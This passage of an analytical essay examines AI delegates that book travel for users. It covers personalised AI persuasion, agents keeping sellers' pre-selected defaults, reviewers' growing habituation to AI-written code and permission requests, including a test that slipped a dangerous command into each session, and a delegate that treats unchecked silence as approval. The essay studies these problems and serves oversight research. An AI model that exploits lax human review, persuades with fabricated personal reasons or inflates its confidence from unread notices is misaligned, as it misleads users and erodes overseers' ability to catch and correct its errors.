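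Replication Index then estimates the average effect for the positive results only, at d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). This is reasonable evidence that some nudges work. A designer can't use it to predict the effect of a new nudge, because even if some nudges helped and others backfired, the average would be positive once the negative results were excluded.

Averages over such different studies may not mean much. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that they are meaningless, and one of the pooled studies shows why somement might think so. It tested larger portions in a cafeteria on some days. The effect looked enormous (d = 3.08) because everyone who finished the main course got the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation tiny. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. For a delegate, it is safer to conclude that defaults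 often stick, sometimes very firmly, and that a company would have to test its own product to find out how often.

None of these studies involved a default tailored to one person, so applying their results to delegates takes some guesswork. A personal recommendation may be more convincing than the default on a company-wide form. But Ana sits through every layover and might start to object, while people fill in a pension form once and have little chance to learn from the result.

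### Reasons drawn from the user's own life

One experiment tested personal recommendations, though as advice and not as a default. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American adults with stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and participants saw market data and arguments for and against each one. They then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking of its own, and ranked the companies again.

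The researchers rotated the AI's ranking through all six possible orders regardless of the participant, so any agreement with the participant was a coincidence. For half of the participants, the AI received facts such as their age, occupation, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. Its evidence and recommendation stayed the same. Separately, for half of the participants, it adapted its writing style to their personality.

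Participants changed their ranking in 59.2% of cases when the AI used facts about their lives, compared with 35.0% when it did not. They also moved further toward the AI's ranking, by a total of 1.48 places across the three companies, compared with 0.98. Whether the AI matched their style made no reliable difference to their rankings.

Yet the personal arguments didn't detectably change how participants rated the AI's answer quality, the soundness of its advice, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust in it, or their willingness to use it again. Participants did notice that it had influenced them more, rating its influence at 5.20 out of 7 instead of 4.46, but noticing evidently didn't stop them from moving toward its ranking. People who started furthest from that ranking moved the most toward it, even though they thought the AI's advice less sound than others did.

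A delegate that keeps making the same mistake about its user could have the same kind of influence. If Ana's delegate writes "I chose this one because you like to keep travel cheap", the sentence mentions her and sounds like a reason, even if it is false. A company that judges its delegate by customer ratings might not notice the mistake.

The effect had limits. Participants changed the order of the companies, but facts about their lives did not produce a larger shift in how likely they said they were to invest in each one. No money was at stake, and the conversation lasted ten minutes at most. The AI also had to argue for its ranking over at least five messages, which is far more persuasion than a booking notice contains. The experiment did not examine how often people leave a delegate's own pick in place.

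### When the delegate accepts a seller's default

Delegates also encounter defaults, since they shop on websites that companies designed to influence human customers. For *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues sent 3,600 AI agents, running on six models, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, and could revise its choices before confirming. In some versions of the shop, one product in each pair was already selected, and in others, one carried a label for the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they pre-selected or labelled, so an agent that ignored these cues would pick that product half the time.

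| What the shop showed | Favoured product chosen, no reasoning | Favoured product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | about 50% | about 50% |
| One product pre-selected | 92% | 86% |
| One product labelled as highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The agents responded more strongly to both cues than the people in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted. Reasoning at length before acting made models less likely to keep a pre-selected product, but slightly more likely to follow other customers. These are averages, and the models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the pre-selected product 48% of the time, down from 84% without reasoning, so the default no longer had any visible effect on it. Pre-selection generally affected the smaller, cheaper models more.

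These agents had no preference model to follow. Their instructions mentioned a meal with friends and asked them to select their "preferred product", so keeping the pre-selected milk didn't conflict with any known preference. A delegate that knows its user dislikes a pre-selected product would probably keep it less often. The danger is greatest when the preference model doesn't cover the choice, and the "silent defaults" that iPrefBench recorded in phone agents suggest that delegates do accept pre-filled values in such cases.

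When a delegate accepts a seller's default, the user may never find out that the seller set it. Suppose an airline's website pre-selects a 30-dollar seat reservation, and Ana's delegate leaves it in place. Ana receives a notice that her delegate has booked her a flight for 270 dollars. On the airline's page she might have distrusted the ticked box and cleared it, but she trusts her delegate, and the reservation looks like part of its recommendation. If the delegate keeps nine in ten of such extras and Ana leaves nine in ten of its bookings alone, she pays for 81% of the extras that sellers pre-select.

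If the delegate later learns from its own bookings, it may even record the airline's default, a reserved seat, as Ana's preference.

### The case for defaults that stick

A default that sticks is useful when it is right. Even when it is slightly wrong, leaving it alone can be the best use of the user's time, as the override rule implies. In the pension study, many employees who would not have got round to signing up began to save, which is another possible benefit.

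Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with Thaler, defends such arrangements in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He argues that people often prefer not to decide because they are busy, know too little about the subject or don't want the responsibility. He considers handing over a decision to be a choice, and forcing those people to decide to be a form of paternalism. He sees more reason to ask people directly when their situations differ so much that a single default would suit few of them. A default tailored to each person could in principle solve that problem.

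His argument fits a good delegate well. Ana decided to stop comparing flights, and software that made her compare them every time would override that decision. But she asked her delegate to apply her preferences, and it is applying one she doesn't have. Her consent therefore justifies a sticky default only as far as its model of her preferences is accurate. The record of the digital twins described earlier suggests this is a real limit.

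Users have some protection against the worst mistakes. According to research reviewed in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether they know about the nudge. If a delegate booked Ana a night on an airport floor, she would soon object. A default has more influence when she has only a mild preference or hasn't thought about the matter, and she is then also less likely to notice a mistake.

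A good default mostly doesn't have to be hard to change to be useful. If Ana likes the flight, she keeps it whether changing it would cost 10 dollars or 150. The higher fee matters only if she doesn't like it. Pensions are a partial exception, because having to make a little effort may stop people from abandoning a savings plan on impulse. Air tickets are another, because airlines usually charge more for changeable tickets. Ana might reasonably accept the 150-dollar fee in return for a lower fare, but only if she trusts her delegate to book the right flight the first time.

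## Why people stop checking a delegate that is usually right

Ana can replace a bad flight only if she notices it, and to notice it she has to open the itinerary before she knows whether anything is wrong. The override rule compares the gain from a better option with the trouble of switching. Checking is more of a gamble, because it takes the same few minutes whether the booking is good or bad.

### The inspection rule

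A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance of spotting it × loss it would prevent > cost of the check.

Suppose Ana values the time it takes to read an itinerary at 3 dollars, and she spots 70% of the mistakes in the ones she reads. She would pay 60 dollars to avoid a bad booking, such as a flight with a long layover when the delegate could have picked a nonstop at the same price. For simplicity, assume she can change the booking for free if she catches the mistake in time.

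Start with scattered errors. The delegate gets 5% of bookings wrong, each for its own reason, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. A check is then worth

0.05 × 0.70 × 60 = 2.10 dollars.

That is less than the 3 dollars it costs, so Ana is sensible to skip it.

Now suppose that 5% is the chance that the preference model contains a standing error, which will spoil her next ten bookings. If she catches it on the first one and corrects the model, she saves 600 dollars, so the check is worth

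0.05 × 0.70 × 600 = 21 dollars.

Skipping the check is now a mistake. Checking would be worthwhile even if Ana had only a 10% chance of spotting the error.

Ana can stop checking after two checks that find nothing. If the first finds nothing, the chance of a standing error falls from 5% to about 1.6%, and a second check, with nine bookings left, is worth about 6 dollars. If that also finds nothing, a third is worth only about 1.60 dollars. This assumes that each check has a separate 70% chance of catching an error. If she missed the layover because she never thinks to look for layovers, she will probably miss it again. It also assumes that the preference model stays the same. An assistant that rewrites its memory in the background can acquire a new standing error at any time, and Ana may not know that she should start checking again.

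The check's 21-dollar value also depends on what she does after finding the error. If she swaps the flight but leaves the line about cheap fares in the preference model, she saves 60 dollars instead of 600, and the check is worth 2.10 dollars.

Users can easily make the first calculation and miss the second, because each notice shows the fare and times for only one booking. Ana seems to risk at most one bad flight by ignoring it. Her experience may not correct that impression. If 95% of bookings are right, scattered errors would give about two in five users at least one bad booking in ten, while standing errors would give 19 users in 20 none and the twentieth ten in a row. A company could truthfully advertise the same 95% accuracy in either case.

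### Reliable systems and wandering attention

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before AI delegates existed. They distinguish automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without seeking or weighing contrary evidence, from complacency, monitoring an automated system too little to catch its failures. Ana shows automation bias if she sees the layover and assumes the delegate had a good reason for it, and complacency if she never opens the itinerary. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises a 2010 account by Parasuraman and Manzey that links the two: both involve a lack of monitoring, and lapses of attention are central to both.

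People are more likely to become complacent about a system that rarely fails. The review *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports complacency in experts as well as novices. It also describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people using an imperfect decision aid are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several other tasks, and they are at the end of a shift. A user who glances at a delegate's booking notice after a day's work is in a similar position.

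"Complacency" usually means checking less than one should, and the inspection rule gives one way to decide how much checking is enough. By that standard, Ana isn't complacent if she ignores scattered errors that occur at a 5% rate, but she is if she ignores the chance of a standing error.

Rare mistakes are also harder to find when people do look. In visual search experiments, people look for a target that appears only some of the time, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Making the target rare can by itself raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that nothing was there, with no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from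 other items.

The laboratory figures may be too high for a user like Ana. The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because a long run of correct "nothing there" answers taught them to expect nothing. Ana gets no such confirmation with her notices. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias.

But people also miss rare targets when they get no feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. The group with the rare target missed it more often, and in most of the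 analyses mind wandering explained more than half of the difference.

The comparison is loose, because Ana has to judge whether a flight suits her, not just whether a T is in the display. It still suggests that her chance of spotting an error won't stay at 70%. As the delegate improves and bad bookings become rarer, she may still open every itinerary but take in less of what she reads.

### How a better delegate can let more errors through

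Even if Ana's attention never wandered, she could catch a smaller share of the errors made by a more accurate delegate. With the same costs as before, checking for scattered errors is worthwhile only while the delegate gets more than about 7.1% of bookings wrong. If she follows the inspection rule exactly, she reads every itinerary when the error rate is above that threshold and none when it is below.

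| Delegate's error rate | Does Ana check? | Uncaught errors per 100 bookings | Cost of uncaught errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Yes | 2.4 | 444 dollars |
| 7% | No | 7 | 420 dollars |
| 2% | No | 2 | 120 dollars |

When the error rate falls from 8% to 7%, Ana stops checking, so the share of errors she catches drops from 70% to zero and almost three times as many get through. Yet she is 24 dollars better off, because she saves 300 dollars' worth of time. When the error rate reaches 2%, fewer errors get through than when she was checking everything at 8%. Real users won't stop this abruptly, but the number of uncaught errors is still the number of errors multiplied by the share the user misses. Halving the errors therefore reduces the number that get through only if that share less than doubles.

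In practice, more reliable aids usually do help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people are faster and more accurate with highly reliable automation than with less reliable automation. It also gives a threshold of roughly 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may do more harm than good. A user who checks less as the delegate improves may therefore make fewer mistakes overall.

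This is less reassuring for standing errors. The table counts each uncaught error as a single $60 loss, but a wrong line in the preference model can keep causing losses until someone corrects it. If Ana stops checking because her delegate has become so good, she also gives up a chance to find the wrong line.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Some of the best evidence on how checking changes over time comes from programming, where many people now review the work of AI agents. An agent proposes a change to a project's code, and a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

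Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal stages. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first stage and 42.4% in the last. Over the same stages, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. But only 52% of reviewers became more approving between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, while 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

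In the same projects, approval of AI-written code rose while approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general. The proposals didn't get shorter either, so later ones were probably not much easier to review.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much work, or they may have approved more out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that someone whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

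That argument is weaker than it sounds, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and an approval usually needs less explanation than a request for changes. Comments would probably have fallen even if the reviewers had read every line as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the code may have improved, since the agents received updates during 2025, and that they did not measure its quality directly.

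They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which counts against the idea that approval rose because the agents got better. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects with much confidence. Defects found later in the approved code would be better evidence. If reviewers approved more faulty code as they gained experience, habit would be the better explanation, and if they approved less, their growing trust was probably deserved.

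Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the proposals. But a code reviewer's task is to check, and reviewers expect to find faults. Ana delegates her bookings so that she won't have to think about them, so she might lose the habit of checking sooner than they would.

### From approving to monitoring

People can also approve fewer steps and still supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

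Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of its turns (a turn is the work it does before stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is a serious alternative to the habit explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, users had interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions presumably found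 the agent worth keeping, so the trend may partly reflect which users stayed.

Six months later, Anthropic published less favourable evidence about human approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests for permission to carry out a single action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so even a careful user would approve most requests. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

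Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had little of their own to lose. Still, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and hardly anyone who had already answered 50 requests stopped it.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan often raises questions about what the user wants, whereas a request to run one command can look like a formality. This suggests that people who click through routine requests still care about the outcome. They probably treat a notice that a flight is booked like a request to run a single command, although they might well have rejected the belief behind the booking.

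A user also has to see a delegate working in order to interrupt it. A programmer can see an agent editing the wrong file and stop it, but Ana's delegate may finish a booking in seconds while she is asleep. If she only gets a notice afterwards, monitoring the delegate instead of approving its actions means reading the notices. To spot a standing error that way, she would have to notice what her last several flights have in common.

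### When the AI gives a wrong answer

In the coding reviews, nobody knew how much of the approved work was bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled the AI's mistakes. They gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

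In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a version of ChatGPT while solving seven puzzles, and another 121 worked without it. Without telling the participants, the researchers set the AI to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People who had access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

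| What the participant had | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| Access to an AI that was right on that puzzle | 71.0% |
| Access to an AI that was wrong on that puzzle | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's effect, because many of those people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. The loss of about 14 percentage points shown in the table is a better measure of the harm. But people with access to the AI rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more puzzles on which the AI was wrong.

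Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They add that it is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. Their participants had no way of knowing that the AI was rigged. When it was right on half of the puzzles, they averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone, but they seldom recognised when it was wrong.

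Another experiment limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer right but showed no clear sign of being worse at telling good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither money nor feedback. They were also slightly more likely to follow good advice, so they were better at telling the two apart.

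The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Ana already has something like the money, since a bad booking costs her 60 dollars, but she doesn't get a message saying "incorrect" after each booking. The experiments also lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people would become more or less careful over months with the same AI.

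### Experts who answered first

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that people followed bad AI advice far less often in a trivia tournament, where 23 experienced players competed alongside 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, the human members of a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI in only 1.5% of opportunities. In 3.7%, they stuck with a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one.

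The players also improved with practice. In a slightly earlier version of the study, Gor and colleagues report that when the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. This suggests that familiarity does not always dull judgement.

But the low figure for following bad advice covers only cases in which the team already had the right answer. In about half of the cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs. When that happened, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and it was right in 73.4% of those cases. Relying on the AI was reasonable, but it gave them little protection when the AI was wrong. Even teams that started with the right answer gave it up more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one.

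In another part of the game, an AI could answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could "mute" an AI to prevent this, much as a user might stop a delegate from acting alone. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, so they weren't trusting the AIs blindly, but their timing was poor. Compared with a policy that knew all the questions and answers in advance, 73% of the muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions were off by much more, about ten questions on average. Someone who drops a delegate after one bad booking may likewise give up a lot of useful help.

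The players had several advantages over Ana. They knew the subject, could talk to one another and quickly learned whether an AI's answer had been right. Each session also lasted only about two hours, so we can't tell from the study whether their judgement would have held up for a year. Most importantly, they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. Ana could make the same comparison if she chose a flight before looking at the delegate's pick, but she would then have done most of the work she wanted to hand over.

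### Why taste is harder to check

The puzzles and trivia questions had correct answers, and programmers can run their code to see whether it works. Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test, compare and review it before releasing it. It suggests that the move from approving to monitoring may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

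Ana needs no expertise to check whether the delegate has her tastes right. Shown two flights side by side, she can say at once whether avoiding a five-hour layover is worth 35 dollars to her, but no one else can check this for her. A programmer who approves a change without reading it may still find the mistake when an automated test fails or the program crashes. Ana gets no such signal when she approves a flight without reading the details. The layover feels like an ordinary part of flying, and she may never trace it to the preference model.

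Software can catch some of a delegate's mistakes by comparing the date on a ticket with the date Ana asked for, checking that the fare is within her budget, or searching a menu for an ingredient she is allergic to. These checks are easy to run and worth having. A company could use them to show that its delegate is right almost all of the time, even though the 240-dollar flight with the five-hour layover would pass all of them.

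## What a delegate can learn from not being overridden

Ana's delegate books a cheap flight with a long layover, sends her a notice and gets no reply. If she read the notice and was happy with the flight, her silence supports the line about cheap fares in the delegate's preference model. If she never opened the notice, the delegate has learned nothing about her. It can't tell which happened, because it gets no reply in either case.

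### What one silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the weight a silence deserves. Write the delegate's confidence in the line as odds, meaning the chance that the line is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Then

new odds = old odds × (chance of silence if right / chance of silence if wrong).

Assume for now that Ana never overrides a pick that suits her, so the top of the fraction is 1. To override a pick that doesn't suit her, she has to look at the booking, notice the problem and act on it. Suppose she looks at 30% of bookings, notices the problem in 70% of the bad ones she looks at, and acts on 60% of the problems she notices. The chance that she overrides a wrong pick is then

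0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, or 12.6%.

She lets the other 87.4% stand. Tapping "approve" without reading the details also counts as silence here. The three chances are invented, but the resulting 12.6% is close to the 13.6% of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study.

Say the delegate starts out 70% confident, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. Each silence multiplies the odds by 1/0.874, or about 1.14. One silence raises its confidence to 73%, and five raise it to 82%.

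Now suppose the designers assumed that users override 80% of wrong picks. Each silence then multiplies the odds by five, and five silences raise the delegate's confidence above 99.9%. The result differs only because of the assumption about how closely Ana checks, and a list of unchallenged bookings can't show which assumption is true.

Ana's silence is even weaker evidence when the trip doesn't test the line. If she would have booked the same flight herself, she is equally likely to stay silent whether the line is right or wrong. If only two of the five trips tested the line, the justified confidence in it is 75%.

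People also override good picks, for example when a meeting moves. If Ana changes 5% of the flights that suit her, five silences justify only 78% confidence. An override is still strong evidence, because it is two and a half times as likely after a wrong pick as after a right one. With these numbers, one override cancels out about eleven silences.

### Silences from the same user

The figure of 82% also assumes that Ana decides afresh each time whether to look, but real users have habits. Suppose that 30% of users open every notice, 70% open none, and the delegate doesn't know which kind Ana is. Users still look at 30% of bookings on average, but repeated silences are now much weaker evidence.

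| Silences in a row | Delegate assumes users override 80% of wrong picks | Ana looks at a random 30% of bookings | Ana looks at all bookings or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 92% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 82% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 77% |

In the last column, confidence never rises above 77%, however many bookings follow. The first few silences make it unlikely that Ana reads her notices and dislikes what she finds. But no number of silences can rule out that she doesn't read them, because someone who doesn't would never object. If the delegate knew for certain that she never looks, its confidence should stay at 70%.

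### How confidence feeds on itself

Confidence matters because a delegate may use it to decide whether to ask. Suppose Ana's delegate asks for approval while it is less than 90% sure, and otherwise books and then notifies her. If it assumes that she overrides 80% of wrong picks, it reaches 92% after a single approval and stops asking, so she gets only notices from then on. People check a reliable system less over time, so suppose she opens one notice in ten. Her chance of overriding a wrong pick falls to 4.2%, and each new silence provides about a third as much evidence as before. After five bookings, the evidence supports a confidence of 76%, but the delegate's confidence is above 99.9%.

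As the delegate becomes more confident, it asks fewer questions, so the user reviews less and stays silent more often. The delegate counts that silence as further support, and the loop repeats whether the line about cheap fares is right or wrong.

It also reduces how much an override changes the delegate's confidence. Suppose Ana swaps a flight after five silences, and the delegate allows for the 5% of good picks that she changes for other reasons. If it assumes the 80% rate, its confidence falls only from 99.98% to 99.7%, and it can attribute the swap to a change of plan. If it uses the 12.6% rate, its confidence falls from 78% to 58%, which is a good reason to ask her about layovers. With the 80% rate, the delegate keeps its standing error even though Ana did what a careful user should do.

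The loop is a risk of one common design, in which each choice the user accepts raises the delegate's confidence, and higher confidence means the user reviews less. A designer can break the loop at any point, for example by making the delegate ask now and then regardless of its confidence.

### The same loop in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films and products, have worked in a similar loop for years. They show people items, people react, and the reactions become training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that even small distortions compound in this loop.

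*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. When a recommender learned from their behaviour once, similar users temporarily became slightly more alike. When it retrained at every step on behaviour it had already influenced, users grew more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, without getting more out of what they consumed. The users whose behaviour had been pushed closest to their nearest neighbour's generally benefited least. Since tastes were fixed, the harm came entirely from the recommender treating choices it had influenced as if users had made them freely.

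Better predictions don't necessarily help, because a model can be accurate at every moment and still narrow what a person ends up with. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a user's interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls when the user ignores it. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and always served the favourites drove those interests to extremes faster than algorithms that were still learning. This result depends on the assumption that interests change.

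In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built simulations from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. They varied how often users followed recommendations and retrained the recommender at regular intervals. When they held the rate of following recommendations fixed, the variety of items each user consumed shrank over time under every recommender they tested. Comparing users only at the end of the simulation can hide this effect, because those who followed recommendations more often had sometimes consumed a wider variety of items.

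Some of that narrowing may have another cause. When the simulated users chose independently, two-fifths of their options came from things they already consumed often. How often they followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had less effect on how it changed later. Even so, a company that compares its delegate's users with non-users at a single moment could miss a slow decline in variety in both groups.

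A delegate has a worse version of the problem. A recommender at least learns from what people click, whereas a delegate that learns from unchallenged bookings is learning from its own decisions. A formula from Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, makes the difference plain. They describe a personal assistant that updates its model M of a user's values V by

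new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V,

where λ is the learning rate. If λ is 0.2 and the user's values hold still, only a third of the original error remains after five updates.

But Ana's delegate doesn't observe V. When she lets a booking stand, the record contains the delegate's own pick, which came from M. With M in place of V, the formula returns M, so the error stays the same however long the record grows. If Ana overrides 12.6% of wrong picks, and each override reveals exactly what she wants, 88% of the error remains after five updates. Tomašev and colleagues' model also lets the assistant pull the user's values toward M, which would close the gap by changing Ana's values.

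### When a choice reveals a preference

Economists traditionally infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Defaults make this difficult because they can change what people choose. If Ana keeps the layover flight when it is already booked but picks the nonstop when she sees both flights first, her choices imply opposite preferences.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose trusting a person's choices only where they agree. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", such as a prominent default, which may sway a choice but shouldn't count in judging what is good for the person. Five hours in an airport are part of the option, because they are the same whoever booked them, but which flight was the default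 is an ancillary condition. By this test, neither of Ana's flights is unambiguously chosen over the other, and the delegate should treat the question as open.

The rule gives a worse answer if Ana has never seen the two flights together. A delegate that applied it to its booking record alone would find dozens of times when a nonstop was available and Ana "chose" the layover, and none when she chose the nonstop, so it would conclude that she clearly prefers the layover.

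Bernheim and Rangel's remedy for this is to discard choices that a person made while mistaken about the available options, for example because she noticed only a few of them. They call such a choice a mistake if the person's better-informed choices contradict it. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitors want to be hit by a car. If the delegate discards every booking that Ana never looked at, one occasion when she saw both flights and took the nonstop is enough for it to conclude that she prefers the nonstop.

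### Learning from people who ignore the default

Bernheim and Rangel's method works best when the same person has chosen under different conditions. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show what can be learned when each person has faced only one default. Their central idea is that choosing against a default reveals a preference, while someone who goes along with it may prefer that option or may have accepted it only because it was the default.

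Let a be the share of people who choose an option when it is not the default, and b the share who end up with it when it is. Those who choose it against the default (a) and those who reject it against the default (1 − b) are the people whose choice doesn't depend on the default. Among them, the share who prefer the option is

a / (a + 1 − b).

In a 2018 draft, Goldin and Reck applied this to the pension plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. When the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in and 14.1% opted out. So the default made no difference to 63.2% of employees (49.1% + 14.1%), and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan.

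The other 36.8% would have taken whichever default they were given, so we can't tell directly from their behaviour what they wanted. The share of all employees who wanted a pension could therefore be anywhere from 49.1%, if none of this group did, to 85.9%, if all of them did. To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck assumed that employees of the same age, sex, race and pay had similar preferences whether or not they followed defaults. On that assumption, about 71% of the default-followers wanted to be enrolled, a smaller share than among the other employees. People who stay silent may therefore have different preferences from those who speak up.

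### One user and one default

Goldin and Reck's formula depends on four assumptions, which hold much less well for a delegate with a single user than for a pension plan.

| Assumption | Pension plan | Ana's delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The default doesn't change what people prefer. | Plausible, unless employees take the default as advice. | Doubtful, because users expect a delegate's pick to be advice. |
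| Who faces which default has nothing to do with what they would choose. | Reasonable, because it depended on the date of hiring. | False, because the delegate makes its best guess the default. |
| People who would choose the same thing under either default really prefer it. | False if, say, employees undervalue the future either way. | False if Ana never thinks about layovers when she books. |
| A default never drives people away from itself. | Plausible. | Plausible, unless Ana rejects picks because a machine made them. |

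The second assumption does the most damage when it fails. Ana always finds the cheap flight already selected, so the delegate never sees what she would do if the nonstop were the default. It can't apply the formula because it has only one of the two numbers required.

The method also needs many people, but a delegate has only one user. The closest substitute is to treat each of Ana's trips as a separate person, which requires her tastes and checking habits to stay fairly stable. Suppose she books 40 trips on which the two flights differ. On 20 chosen at random, the delegate pre-selects the nonstop, and she keeps it 18 times. On the other 20 it pre-selects the layover, and she switches to the nonstop 6 times. Then a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, so her choice was independent of the default on 40% of trips, and she preferred the nonstop on 75% of those.

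Counting only her overrides gives the same 75%, because she switched to the nonstop in six of the eight. The 32 trips on which she went along with the delegate don't affect the calculation. Somebody who flies six times a year would take nearly seven years to make 40 trips, and her tastes may have changed by then.

If the delegate pre-selects the layover every time, as it does now, it can infer from six overrides in 20 trips that Ana prefers the nonstop on between 30% and 100% of them. If it treated the 14 trips without an override as agreement, it would estimate 30%, the lowest figure in that range.

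### Why people say they approve

Some programmers say they approve AI agents' requests without checking them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they respond when an agent asks for permission to run a command or change a file. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that after noticing the requests were all alike, "I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything".

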